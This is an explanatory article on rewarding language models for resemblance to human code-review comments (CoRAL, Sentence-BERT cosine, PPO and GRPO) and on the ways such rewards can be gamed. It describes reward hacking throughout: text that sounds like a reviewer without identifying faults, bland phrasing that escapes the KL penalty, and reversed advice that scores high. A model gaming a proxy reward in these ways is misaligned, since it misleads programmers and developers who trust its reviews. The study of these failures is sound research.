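# Rewarding a model for resembling human reviewers' comments, and how such rewards can be gamed

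## What does it mean to reward a model for resembling a human reviewer?

Language models now do some of the reviewing that people do, such as pointing out problems in code, academic papers and chatbot answers. One way to train a model for this is to have it comment on work that a human has already reviewed. A program then scores how close the model's comment is in meaning to the reviewer's. This score is the reward, and training adjusts the model to increase it. The model's comment doesn't have to match the reviewer's wording, and no one has to grade it by hand. But a comment can resemble a reviewer's without identifying any problem, so the reward can rise without the reviewing getting better.

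### Review comments as training data

A review comment is a short text that points out a problem in a piece of work. Code review produces many of them. On a platform such as GitHub, a programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the change as a pull request. Colleagues read the changed lines and write comments beside them, and the programmer revises the code. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) calls one pass through these steps a review round.

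GitHub stores each code change, the reviewers' comments and the revisions, and open-source projects leave all of it public. Li and colleagues collected about 2.5 million commented code changes from 7.9 million pull requests in 1,161 projects. To train a model to write comments, they kept about 118,000 pairs, each a code change with one comment. They removed comments by the change's own author, and where several comments concerned the same lines, they kept only the earliest. Each comment in the data is therefore one thing a reviewer said about the code, and there may have been others.

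*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes CoRAL, a system that trains a language model to write code review comments. The running example comes from this paper. A program decodes a list of arguments in a loop and declares the result variable again on every pass. The human reviewer wrote, "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" The paper also gives a comment that a model might write instead, which advises initialising the variable before the 'for' block to prevent redundant reassignments. The two comments share almost no words, but a programmer would make the same edit after reading either. The human's comment is the reference comment, which the model's comment is compared with.

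### Measuring closeness in meaning

The comparison needs an encoder, a model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. CoRAL uses a type of encoder that Reimers and Gurevych (2019) introduced in *Sentence-BERT*. They started from BERT, an earlier language model that outputs a separate list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, and averaged these lists into one. They then trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. After this training, texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together.

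Reimers and Gurevych originally built their encoder for speed. BERT takes about 65 hours to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences because it has to process every possible pair. Their encoder processes each sentence once, which cuts the time to about five seconds. A reward also has to be fast to compute, since a training run computes it for every comment the model generates.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, where an embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the products for (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each embedding has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Their cosine similarity is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle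 of about 27 degrees. The cosine similarity of (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1) is 0, because they are at a right angle. The cosine similarity of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) is exactly 1, because doubling every number leaves the direction unchanged. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

A similarity reward is a training reward equal to, or computed from, a score for how closely the model's comment resembles a reference comment. The score is calculated from those two texts alone, without the code under review.

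### From imitation to reward

CoRAL's model goes through two stages of training, and the human comment plays a different part in each.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing language model on examples of the output its developers want. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning gives the model the code change and the reference comment up to some point, then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the reviewer's actual next token more probable. The aim is to minimise the sum, over all tokens of the comment, of the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the model gives "declaration" a probability of 0.5 after "can you move the", the word adds 0.69 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. A model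 inclined to open with "Consider" is therefore penalised at the first word, even if the rest of its advice would have been sound. Ben Sghaier and colleagues object that the usual training penalises valid differences in wording in this way.

Reinforcement learning, the second stage, scores whole texts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that fine-tuning updates the model per token towards a specific response, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the whole response and indicates what a better one looks like. The model being trained is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. It receives the code change and writes a complete comment. The encoder embeds this comment and the reference comment, and the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is the score. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights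 to make high-scoring comments more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats with another code change.

The policy sees the work under review but never the reference comment, so it cannot copy that comment. It receives only one score per comment, which doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. (If fine-tuning and reward training use the same pairs, the policy may have memorized some of the reference comment, but that doesn't help with code it hasn't seen.) Over many thousands of scores, the policy can still learn what kind of text tends to resemble reviewers' comments. Part of what it learns is what reviewers object to, which is the goal, and part may be only how they phrase things.

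CoRAL updates its model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling outputs from the current policy and making several rounds of small weight changes on that sample. It clips the objective so that pushing the probability of a choice beyond a set band, for instance 20 per cent above or below its old value, brings no further gain.

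Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still move a policy far from the starting model. CoRAL therefore also subtracts a KL penalty from the similarity score. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and the penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives the usual per-token form, which is a coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the token to the starting model's. If the policy has made a token twice as probable, the penalty for that token is 0.69 times the coefficient.

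Ben Sghaier and colleagues include the penalty because without it the model might produce meaningless text that scores well. The penalty should work well against such text, since the starting model gives gibberish a very low probability. It offers much less protection against a bland sentence such as "please simplify this", which was already probable under the starting model and so incurs almost no penalty. This follows from the formula and is not a finding about CoRAL. Some recent training runs omit the penalty, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

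### How small differences in similarity become large ones

A raw score of 0.43 may be excellent for one code change and poor for another, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need this second model. The policy writes several comments on the same code change. GRPO calculates each comment's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the comment's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Every token in the comment receives the same advantage, whose sign and size determine which way the token's probability moves and how strongly.

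Suppose four comments on one code change have cosines of 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. Their mean is 0.425 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so the best comment is 0.015, or 1.34 standard deviations, above the mean. If four other comments have cosines of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best is ten times as far above its mean, but the standard deviation is also ten times as large, so the best comment is still 1.34 standard deviations above the mean.

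| Comment | Cosine, narrow group | Cosine, wide group | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.41 | 0.1 | −1.34 |
| Third | 0.42 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Second | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Best | 0.44 | 0.4 | 1.34 |

These figures use a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of comments, four. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one fewer, which would give 1.16 and 0.39 instead of 1.34 and 0.45, again the same for both groups. The effect is strongest with only two comments per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference then matters, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

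Rescaling the similarity score therefore has no effect by itself. *Shaping Explanations* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model to write explanations close to reference ones, multiplies its similarity term by four because cosines among explanations are generally high. *Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) maps the cosine onto a scale from 0 to 1. When similarity is the only reward, such a factor cancels because it multiplies both the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation. It matters only when there is a second reward, such as the accuracy score in the speech paper, because it then changes how much similarity counts relative to that reward.

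Magnifying a difference of 0.01 in cosine is useful if it reflects a real difference in meaning, but if it comes from a quirk of the encoder, the policy learns the quirk just as strongly. Experiments on other tasks suggest that this worry is justified. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as a true value plus noise and shows that the division amplifies the noise when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model for open-ended text, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the output. It made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

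*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar hazard in recommendation, where the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If only one list in a group hits an item, that hit earns the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. The paper presents this magnification of a single vote as a worst case. One run with this reward went out of control, while another, which used a different model and a control on length, trained normally.

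None of these experiments used review comments, but one policy's comments on the same code change are likely to be similar, so their rewards would likely cluster. The effect also depends on the variant of the algorithm. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO differs from Dr. GRPO, a revision of it, by dividing by the standard deviation; both subtract the mean. Without the division, the narrow group in the table would move the policy a tenth as much as the wide one.

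### Resembling the reviewer and finding the problem

A similarity reward is a kind of label-matching reward, which is any reward for agreeing with a recorded human judgment, whether a verdict, a rating or a comment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model matching a human verdict without recognizing the reason for it. The model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator prefers the first because the second contains historical inaccuracies. The model also picks the first and earns the full reward, but it writes in its critique that both answers are factually correct and praises the first for its structure. A random choice between two answers would match the annotator's half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore add a reward for similarity between the model's critique and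 the human's. A written critique is much harder to match by luck than a verdict, though it can also be partly right.

All such rewards stand in for something developers want but cannot compute. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the true reward function, which nobody has access to, from the proxy reward function used in training. In code review, the true reward would be something like "this comment helps the programmer fix a real fault", and the proxy is similarity to the reference comment. Lambert warns that training against a proxy is prone to over-optimisation. Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. The term does not imply intent, since training makes higher-scoring text more probable in the same way whether the score came from understanding the code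 or from sounding like a reviewer.

The similarity reward mostly succeeds in the running example, since the model's comment recommends the edit that the human asked for. But the comment gives the wrong reason. The revised code still assigns the variable a new value on every pass through the loop, so moving the declaration avoids repeated declarations but doesn't prevent any reassignments. A careful reviewer might accept the advice and correct the explanation, whereas a single cosine similarity combines both in one number.

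For other comments on the same code, resemblance would be an even poorer measure of usefulness. "This loop could be cleaner" is on the reviewer's topic but identifies nothing to fix, so if it scores higher than an unrelated sentence, the difference rewards resemblance alone. If the decoding step could fail and the program ignored the failure, a comment pointing this out would catch a worse fault than the misplaced declaration. It would probably still score lower than a paraphrase of the reviewer's request, because the reviewer wrote about something else.

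## What does embedding similarity capture that word overlap misses, and what does it miss itself?

For years, researchers who build automatic reviewers mostly scored a generated comment by counting the words it shared with a human reviewer's. Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better, but it is less reliable at distinguishing advice from its opposite, and a comment can score well while raising the wrong kind of problem.

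### How BLEU misjudges review comments

The usual measure of word overlap is BLEU, borrowed from machine translation. It splits the generated comment and the reference comment into tokens, here words and punctuation marks, and calculates the share of the generated comment's tokens that also occur in the reference. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four tokens. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty factor of exp(1 − r/c) if the generated comment is shorter than the reference, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the generated comment. A five-token comment with a ten-token reference therefore keeps only 37 per cent of its score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

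*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives three real cases, with the cosine similarity of each pair and a human grade from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 5 (identical to it).

| Reference comment | Generated comment | BLEU | Cosine | Human grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We don't need super here | Unnecessary call to super | 17.53 | 0.512 | 4 |
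| Why waste time whitelisting it? | Why do you want to whitelist it at the end? | 12.88 | 0.636 | 4 |
| swallow? | stringbuilder? | 70.71 | 0.219 | 1 |

In the first case, the code contained the line "super();", which calls the setup code of a parent class. Both comments tell the programmer to remove the call, but they share only the word "super". In the third case, the reviewer asked whether the program swallows an error, meaning that it catches the error and then ignores it. The other comment is about StringBuilder, a Java tool for assembling text, which is unrelated to the reviewer's question. It still has by far the highest BLEU score of the three.

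The score of 70.71 comes from a shared question mark, which is one of the two tokens in each comment. Half the tokens therefore match, but the two-token sequences don't, and the comments are too short to contain longer sequences. The plain formula would give a score of zero. To avoid this, many implementations add one to the counts for sequences of two or more tokens. The shares of matching sequences of one to four tokens are then 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.7071. Very short comments can therefore score well by accident.

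BLEU also misjudges the running example. Suppose a model reversed the reviewer's request and wrote, "can you move the declaration inside the loop?" The plain BLEU formula gives this about 53, because most of the word sequences are unchanged. It gives the sound suggestion to initialise the variable before the 'for' block a 0, because that suggestion shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Guo and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, saying that BLEU cannot distinguish an insightful suggestion from a similarly worded one that is wrong. Their benchmark still includes BLEU, alongside checks on the comment's location and scores from language models.

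### How well each measure agrees with human graders

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on 1,291 code changes, each with one reviewer's comment. Four existing tools each generated one comment per change, for a total of 5,164. Three of the researchers graded them all on the five-point scale, where a 4 meant the same content in different words. The team used Spearman rank correlation to compare each automatic measure's ordering of the comments with the order of the human grades (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

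BLEU reached 0.22, and two other measures of word overlap did about as well. The best of five encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, reached 0.38. Two LLM judges, which received both comments and the grading rules, did best, with GPT-4o at 0.47 and DeepSeek-Coder at 0.49. CodeBERT, an encoder trained on both code and ordinary language, reached only 0.12, worse than BLEU. Training on code evidently doesn't make a model good at placing comments of similar meaning close together.

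This is the main evidence for paraphrase-tolerant matching of review comments, and it has limits. The graders compared each comment with the reference and did not assess the code, so the correlations measure agreement with the reviewer, not correctness. The grades were also very lopsided, with 91 per cent of the comments receiving a 1 and only 88 comments receiving a 4 or 5. GPT-4o matched the human grade exactly 80 per cent of the time, less than the 91 per cent it would have matched by grading every comment 1. The rank correlation is more informative because a grader that gives every comment the same grade gets no credit under it.

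The study also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two sets of scores lie, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Between unrelated comments and equivalent ones, it was 0.44 for BLEU and 0.73 for embeddings. Between comments that made part of the reviewer's point (grade 3) and comments that made all of it (grade 4), it was 0.20 for BLEU and 0.22 for embeddings. Embeddings are thus much better than BLEU at picking out comments on the reviewer's subject, but hardly better at telling a partial match from a full one. The second comparison is rough because only about 110 comments had grade 3 or 4.

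Jiang and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge does better because it processes both comments together and can check one against the other, whereas an encoder embeds each separately. A judge also takes more compute, because every pair needs its own query.

### Same topic, opposite advice

The reversed request in the running example is a hard case for an encoder. It concerns the same declaration and loop as the reviewer's comment and has the same polite form, but following it would leave the code as it is.

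Several recent papers report that encoders place a sentence and its negation close together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that SONAR, a sentence encoder, gives a cosine of 0.96 for two 2001 funding announcements that are identical except that one says funding "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) is closer to the case of a similarity reward, because it compares a model's answer with a reference answer. Of the sentences compared with the reference, the model's conclusion was the closest and the negated reference was second.

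Broader tests support those single examples. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses three sentences and checks whether encoders place the first much closer to the second than to the third, as they should. Most of the general-purpose encoders it tried failed. *Sentence Smith* (2025) automatically changes the meaning of sentences, then checks which edits mislead encoders. Its figure is 29 per cent for negation and about 9 per cent for replacing a word with a more general one. It also describes many encoders as moderately robust to negation, so the weakness is partial.

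The most useful experiment for judging a reward is in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026), which examines AI agent systems that accept a text if its embedding has a high enough cosine similarity to that of an approved text. The first comparison used naturally written texts. Reversals changed only a word or two to reverse the original's meaning, while faithful restatements used mostly new words. Word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, averaged about 0.72 for the reversals and 0.06 for the restatements. Across nine configurations and 20 original texts, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. The restatement moved it between 2.6 and 10.3 times as far.

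That comparison changes both the meaning and the amount of rewording, so it can't show on its own whether encoders represent negation. When the experiment controlled for word overlap, reversal moved the embedding more than restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encoders did register the change of meaning, but in the first comparison the larger effect of new wording hid it.

The running example falls under the first comparison. The reversed request shares six of nine distinct words with the reviewer's request, an overlap of 0.67, while the valid paraphrase shares almost none. On this evidence, the reversed request would probably receive the higher cosine, although it is wrong and the paraphrase recommends the right edit. A policy in training would seldom produce such a close copy, since it never sees the reference comment. More often it writes several comments in its own words, some right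 and some wrong. The controlled result is the better guide to that case, and it is more encouraging. Even so, comments in one group will differ in wording as well as in advice, and the wording could easily account for more of the difference in their scores.

Encoders like Sentence-BERT average over all the tokens, so they probably handle other details poorly too. In a long comment, the word "not" contributes one list of numbers among dozens, though it also affects the lists for the words around it. "The client should wait for the server" and "the server should wait for the client" contain the same words, and their embeddings differ only because a word's position and neighbours affect its list. Similarly, if a comment swaps two numbers or two variable names, most of what goes into the average stays the same, but a programmer who followed the comment would make the wrong change. This argument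 is based on how the encoder computes its output, and it doesn't establish how large the effect is in real review comments.

Further training can reduce the problem. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* describes PAWS, a 2019 collection of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. Models failed on these pairs until they were trained on similar ones. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) applies this approach to encoders, training them further on groups of three sentences written by a large language model. This makes the encoders more sensitive to negation and to words that express uncertainty. Sensitivity to uncertainty also matters in reviewing, because "this will crash" and "this might crash" call for different responses.

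### Why a cosine of 0.6 can mean very little

Unrelated texts usually have a cosine similarity above 0. For example, "stringbuilder?" and "swallow?" scored 0.219. But research papers often report section-level average cosines as if 0 meant "unrelated".

Unrelated texts can have a cosine similarity above 0 because their embeddings share a component that doesn't depend on content. Suppose an encoder gives two unrelated texts the embeddings (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4), where the first number is 3 for every text and only the other two depend on content. Both embeddings have length 5, and the products of their corresponding numbers add up to 9, so the cosine is 9/25, or 0.36. Without the shared first number, it would be 0. Encoders can develop such a component because their training rewards placing similar texts closer together than dissimilar ones, but doesn't require dissimilar texts to be at a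 right angle.

Review comments also resemble each other because they are mostly short, concern program code, and often politely ask for a change. The embeddings of two comments about entirely different faults will therefore tend to be closer than those of a comment and a recipe.

A cosine value can be interpreted only for a particular encoder and a particular kind of text. For *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024), annotators recorded which of a list of statements about a code change each generated review addressed. Of the roughly 5,700 pairs of a review and a statement, about 34 per cent were real matches. Among pairs that an encoder scored above 0.6, 41 per cent were real matches, only slightly better than picking pairs at random. Above 0.8, the share rose to 62 per cent, but that threshold missed more than half of the real matches. In the examples from Jiang and colleagues, by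 contrast, graders considered a comment with a cosine of 0.512 equivalent to the reference.

A comment's form also affects its score. Naik and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the reviews that scored far too high on their embedding-based metric contained code snippets, compared with 28 per cent of all reviews and 12 per cent of those that scored far too low. They conclude that code in a comment can inflate similarity. Brief comments such as "Why do we need these imports" tended to score too low, because they contain few words for the encoder to match.

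A sensible baseline for a reported similarity is the average cosine between the model's comments and reviewers' comments on *other* code changes. Only the part above that average can reflect anything about the specific code being reviewed. The baseline is very important when an average cosine is used to measure how well a model reviews, but it matters less in GRPO training, which already subtracts the group's mean.

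### High similarity with the wrong kind of problem

*Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes RevAgent, a system for generating review comments. Five of its models each specialise in one kind of issue, namely refactoring (improving the structure of code), bug fixes, testing, logging or documentation, and a sixth chooses among their comments. The researchers trained the system by supervised fine-tuning, without a similarity reward. They measured the cosine between Sentence-BERT embeddings, multiplied by 100, and how often the system chose the right kind of issue. This allows a direct comparison between similarity and a simple test of understanding.

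They built RevAgent on four different language models. Similarity hardly varied between them, ranging from 47.96 to 48.97, while accuracy on the kind of issue ranged from 54.13 to 67.13 per cent. The version based on Llama-3-8B, for example, had a similarity of 47.96 and chose the right kind 56.52 per cent of the time. The version with the highest similarity had the lowest accuracy. For the most accurate version, which used DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the paper gives separate results for each kind of issue:

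| Kind of issue | Code changes tested | Similarity (× 100) | Right kind chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | 3,465 | 48.23 | 82.48% |
| Bug fix | 687 | 49.29 | 21.69% |
| Testing | 120 | 43.73 | 14.17% |
| Logging | 48 | 49.37 | 8.33% |
| Documentation | 234 | 49.61 | 12.39% |

RevAgent usually misidentified bug fixes and usually recognised refactoring, yet similarity was slightly higher for bug fixes. Comments on some kinds of issue may be more alike than comments on others, so this comparison is rough. Across all kinds of issue, the paper reports an average similarity of 49.25 when RevAgent chose the right kind and 46.51 when it chose the wrong one, a difference of less than three points.

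CodeAgent, another system in the same test, scored 4.68, and one of its outputs was an apology for being unable to write a file. Most of the gap between the score of a useless output and RevAgent's therefore seems to come from writing a plausible comment about the code, and very little from choosing the right kind of issue.

The accuracy figures have weaknesses too. About 76 per cent of the test cases were refactoring, so a system that always answered "refactoring" would beat every version of RevAgent. One competitor nearly did this and reached 76.35 per cent, with a similarity of only 19.08. The labels came from a language model, not the reviewers. The categories are also broad, so a comment can correctly concern a bug fix but describe a bug that isn't there, and a comment in the wrong category may still ask for the right edit. Accuracy on the kind of issue tests one necessary part of a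 review, while similarity responds to many parts at once, including phrasing, and doesn't show which of them matched.

The paper also contains evidence in favour of similarity. Two experienced programmers rated comments from five systems on 384 code changes, without using the reference comments as a standard. RevAgent received the highest average rating for accuracy, 3.6 out of 5, and CodeAgent the lowest, 1.3. These ratings put the five systems in the same order as similarity did, except that two systems tied in the human ratings. Average similarity can thus rank systems that differ widely in quality. Using similarity as a reward is harder, because it has to rank individual comments on the same code change, often from the same model.

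One variation suggests that saying more can raise embedding similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues let the sixth model merge several suitable comments instead of choosing one. With the two Qwen models, similarity rose (from 48.58 to 50.02 for the smaller one) while BLEU fell by about half. With the other two models, similarity fell. The authors attribute the gain to richer meaning, but a merged comment also has more chances to match something the reviewer mentioned.

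### More than one valid comment

Tolerance for paraphrase doesn't help when a model makes a different, equally valid point. Naik and colleagues call code review a one-to-many problem and describe a case where a programmer added a check on an identifier. The reviewer wondered whether converting the identifier to text would slow the program down. The model's comment was that the check looked for an identifier made up entirely of zeros, which would rarely occur, and it suggested a better test. The researchers consider both comments valid, but the model's comment scored 0.0458 out of 1 on BLEU. A better encoder might score it somewhat higher because both comments concern the same line, but it shouldn't treat two different points as equivalent.

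CRScore, proposed by Naik and colleagues, replaces the single reference comment with a list of points that a review might address. A language model writes statements about what the code change does and its possible consequences. Programs that analyse code without running it add any faults they detect. An encoder then compares each review sentence with each listed item and counts a match when their cosine similarity exceeds about 0.73. CRScore measures conciseness as the share of review sentences with a match, and comprehensiveness as the share of listed items with a match. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. If two of a review's three sentences match and together cover two of five items, the shares are 0.67 and 0.4, and the score is 0.5.

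On 300 code changes, CRScore had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of relevance, while BLEU's correlation was almost exactly zero. The raters worked from a corrected version of the kind of list CRScore uses, which may have favoured it, although the authors argue that the corrections guard against this. GPT-4o did better still, at 0.61, when it compared each review with the single human comment. This counts more against the one-to-many argument, because a single reference apparently contains more usable information than BLEU can extract.

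CRScore also relies on cosine similarity to find matches, so it keeps some of the weaknesses of embeddings. Because the list it compares reviews with includes plain descriptions of the change, a review that only restates what the code does can match several items without finding a fault.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, drop textual similarity altogether. They argue that the same issue can be described in many ways, that high similarity may reflect style, and that a text comparison can miss a change from "and" to "or" that alters what a program does. Instead, they took 45 C++ faults that had caused a company financial losses, found the code change that introduced each one, and had automatic reviewers examine that change.

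Their main measure, key bug inclusion, is the percentage of these faults that the reviewer's comments identify. The false alarm rate is the percentage of comments that are irrelevant or wrong. A combined index is the harmonic mean of key bug inclusion and 100 minus the false alarm rate. One version of their system identified 20 per cent of the faults with a false alarm rate of 75.37 per cent, which gives an index of 22.07. A fourth measure is whether comments point to the correct lines, because a programmer has to find the fault before fixing it.

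By these measures, older systems that had scored respectably on textual similarity did very badly. LLaMA-Reviewer, whose comments scored between 43.78 and 45.50 for similarity in the RevAgent tests, identified one fault out of 45. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two tests used different code, and Lu and colleagues asked for reviews of entire code changes, whereas LLaMA-Reviewer was trained on short excerpts. The best result Lu and colleagues reported for key bug inclusion was 42 per cent, with about 91 per cent of comments being false alarms.

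Counting known faults avoids rewarding a comment for its style, but it also narrows what counts as a good review. The request to move a declaration out of a loop would not raise key bug inclusion unless the declaration had caused a recorded loss, and Lu and colleagues might well class the request as a nitpick.

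## How have models been trained on embedding similarity, and did they improve?

CoRAL, the source of the running example, is the clearest test of rewarding a model for similarity to reviewers' comments. Its developers believe it was the first system to use reinforcement learning to write review comments. Training made its comments more similar to the reviewers', but the developers tested usefulness only on a version trained with a different reward. Better evidence on whether similarity rewards help therefore comes from other tasks, where some models improved and others got worse.

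### Training CoRAL

Ben Sghaier and colleagues developed CoRAL using 176,616 review rounds that Li, Duan and colleagues had collected from public GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Each round consists of the submitted code, one reviewer's comment and the programmer's revised code. They trained on 85 per cent of the rounds, used 7.5 per cent to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 7.5 per cent, about 13,000 rounds.

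The developers first fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, an open seven-billion-weight language model trained mostly on program code, to reproduce each reviewer's comment from the code change. They allowed up to five passes over the data. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Fine-tuning took 113 hours on four graphics processors. The resulting model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the baseline, so comparing it with the later versions shows what reinforcement learning added.

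In the second step, the developers set up the reward, which for the similarity version is the Sentence-BERT cosine described earlier. In the third, they trained the policy with PPO to maximise this score minus a KL penalty:

reward = s − λD

Here s is the similarity score, D is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, and λ is a number that sets how much divergence costs. Suppose λ is 0.1. A comment with a similarity of 0.45 and a divergence of 0.5 earns 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. A comment with a similarity of 0.50 and a divergence of 2 earns only 0.30, so training favours the first comment although it resembles the reviewer's less. (The paper's own definition of the KL term contains an extra minus sign, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the starting model. Its text clearly describes a penalty.)

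### A reward for comments that lead to the right repair

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also tried a reward that doesn't use the reviewer's comment. They illustrate the need for it with a short function that looks up a user's data and returns an empty result if there is none. A model might generate the comment, "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written." This is true, since one line can replace the function's five, but it doesn't tell the programmer what to change.

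To discourage such comments, the developers trained a second copy of CodeLlama-7B to repair code by producing the programmer's revision from the submitted code and the reviewer's comment. During reinforcement learning, this model received the policy's comment in place of the reviewer's, and the reward depended on how well that comment helped it produce the programmer's revision.

This reward has two versions. In one, the repair model writes a revision, and CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for code, measures its overlap with the programmer's revision. The other uses the repair model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the programmer's revision a higher probability. A lower loss earns a higher reward.

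In the running example, the repair reward should handle both comments that cause trouble for an encoder. A competent repair model can move the declaration whether the comment says "outside of the loop" or "before the 'for' block". If the comment says to put the declaration inside the loop, the model is unlikely to make the programmer's edit, and the reward should fall. This is an inference from the reward's design, since the developers did not test reversed comments.

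The repair reward still depends on matching a label, which is the programmer's revised code. Suppose the program ignores decoding failures, and the policy points this out instead of mentioning the declaration. A good repair model would add a check for the failure. The programmer only moved the declaration, so the two revisions would differ, and the policy would probably get a lower reward for this comment than for the less important one about the declaration.

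It is also unclear how much of the repair score depends on the comment. Programmers usually leave most of the code alone when they respond to a reviewer, so a repair model that copied the submitted code would overlap heavily with the revision. This may be why the average CrystalBLEU score was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning began. The repair model could also sometimes guess the edit from the code, even if the comment was vague. Running it without a comment would show how much of the score doesn't depend on the comment.

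### Did CoRAL's comments get better?

The developers averaged each reward over the test rounds before and after reinforcement learning. They also calculated the BLEU score of each generated comment against the reviewer's.

| Version | Average reward before | Average reward after | Median BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 7.05 |
| Similarity reward | 0.18 | 0.29 | 7.68 |
| Repair reward, loss (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 7.31 |
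| Repair reward, CrystalBLEU | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

Average similarity rose by about 60 per cent, from 0.18 to 0.29. The policy had not trained on the test rounds, so what it learned carries over to new code. It may have become better at finding what reviewers object to, or only at sounding like them. The baseline suggested earlier, similarity to reviewers' comments on *other* code changes, would help distinguish the two. If that baseline also rose by 0.11, the policy would have learned only the general style and subject matter of reviews.

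BLEU is the only other measure that the paper applies to the similarity-trained version. Median BLEU rose by 0.63, and since the reward didn't include BLEU, this is some evidence that the policy did more than exploit quirks of the encoder. But BLEU uses the same reference comment as the reward, and Jiang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed only weakly with human grades of review comments. The similarity-trained version also had no statistically significant advantage in BLEU over the version trained on repair loss.

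The reported effect sizes are harder to interpret. They use Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Its size is 0.851 for the CrystalBLEU version against the baseline. If ties are ignored, the CrystalBLEU version would score higher in about 93 per cent of random pairs. For the similarity version the size is 0.441, or about 72 per cent. BLEU scores of single comments usually vary widely, so medians as close as 7.05 and 8.67 would not normally go with so little overlap between the groups. The medians are probably safer to rely on.

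The version with the highest BLEU score was not rewarded for resembling the reviewer's comment. This may be because a comment has to describe the right edit to earn the repair reward, and the reviewer's comment usually describes the same edit. The repair model was also trained on reviewers' comments, so it may work best with comments in similar wording. In that case, the repair reward would also indirectly favour comments that sound like a reviewer's.

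To test usefulness, the developers used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as a judge. It received the code file, the change and two comments in random order, and chose the more useful comment or declared a tie. The prompt defined a useful comment as one that identifies a relevant problem, states it clearly and briefly, and leads to a suggestion the programmer can act on. The judge did not receive the reviewer's comment, so this test does not measure resemblance to it.

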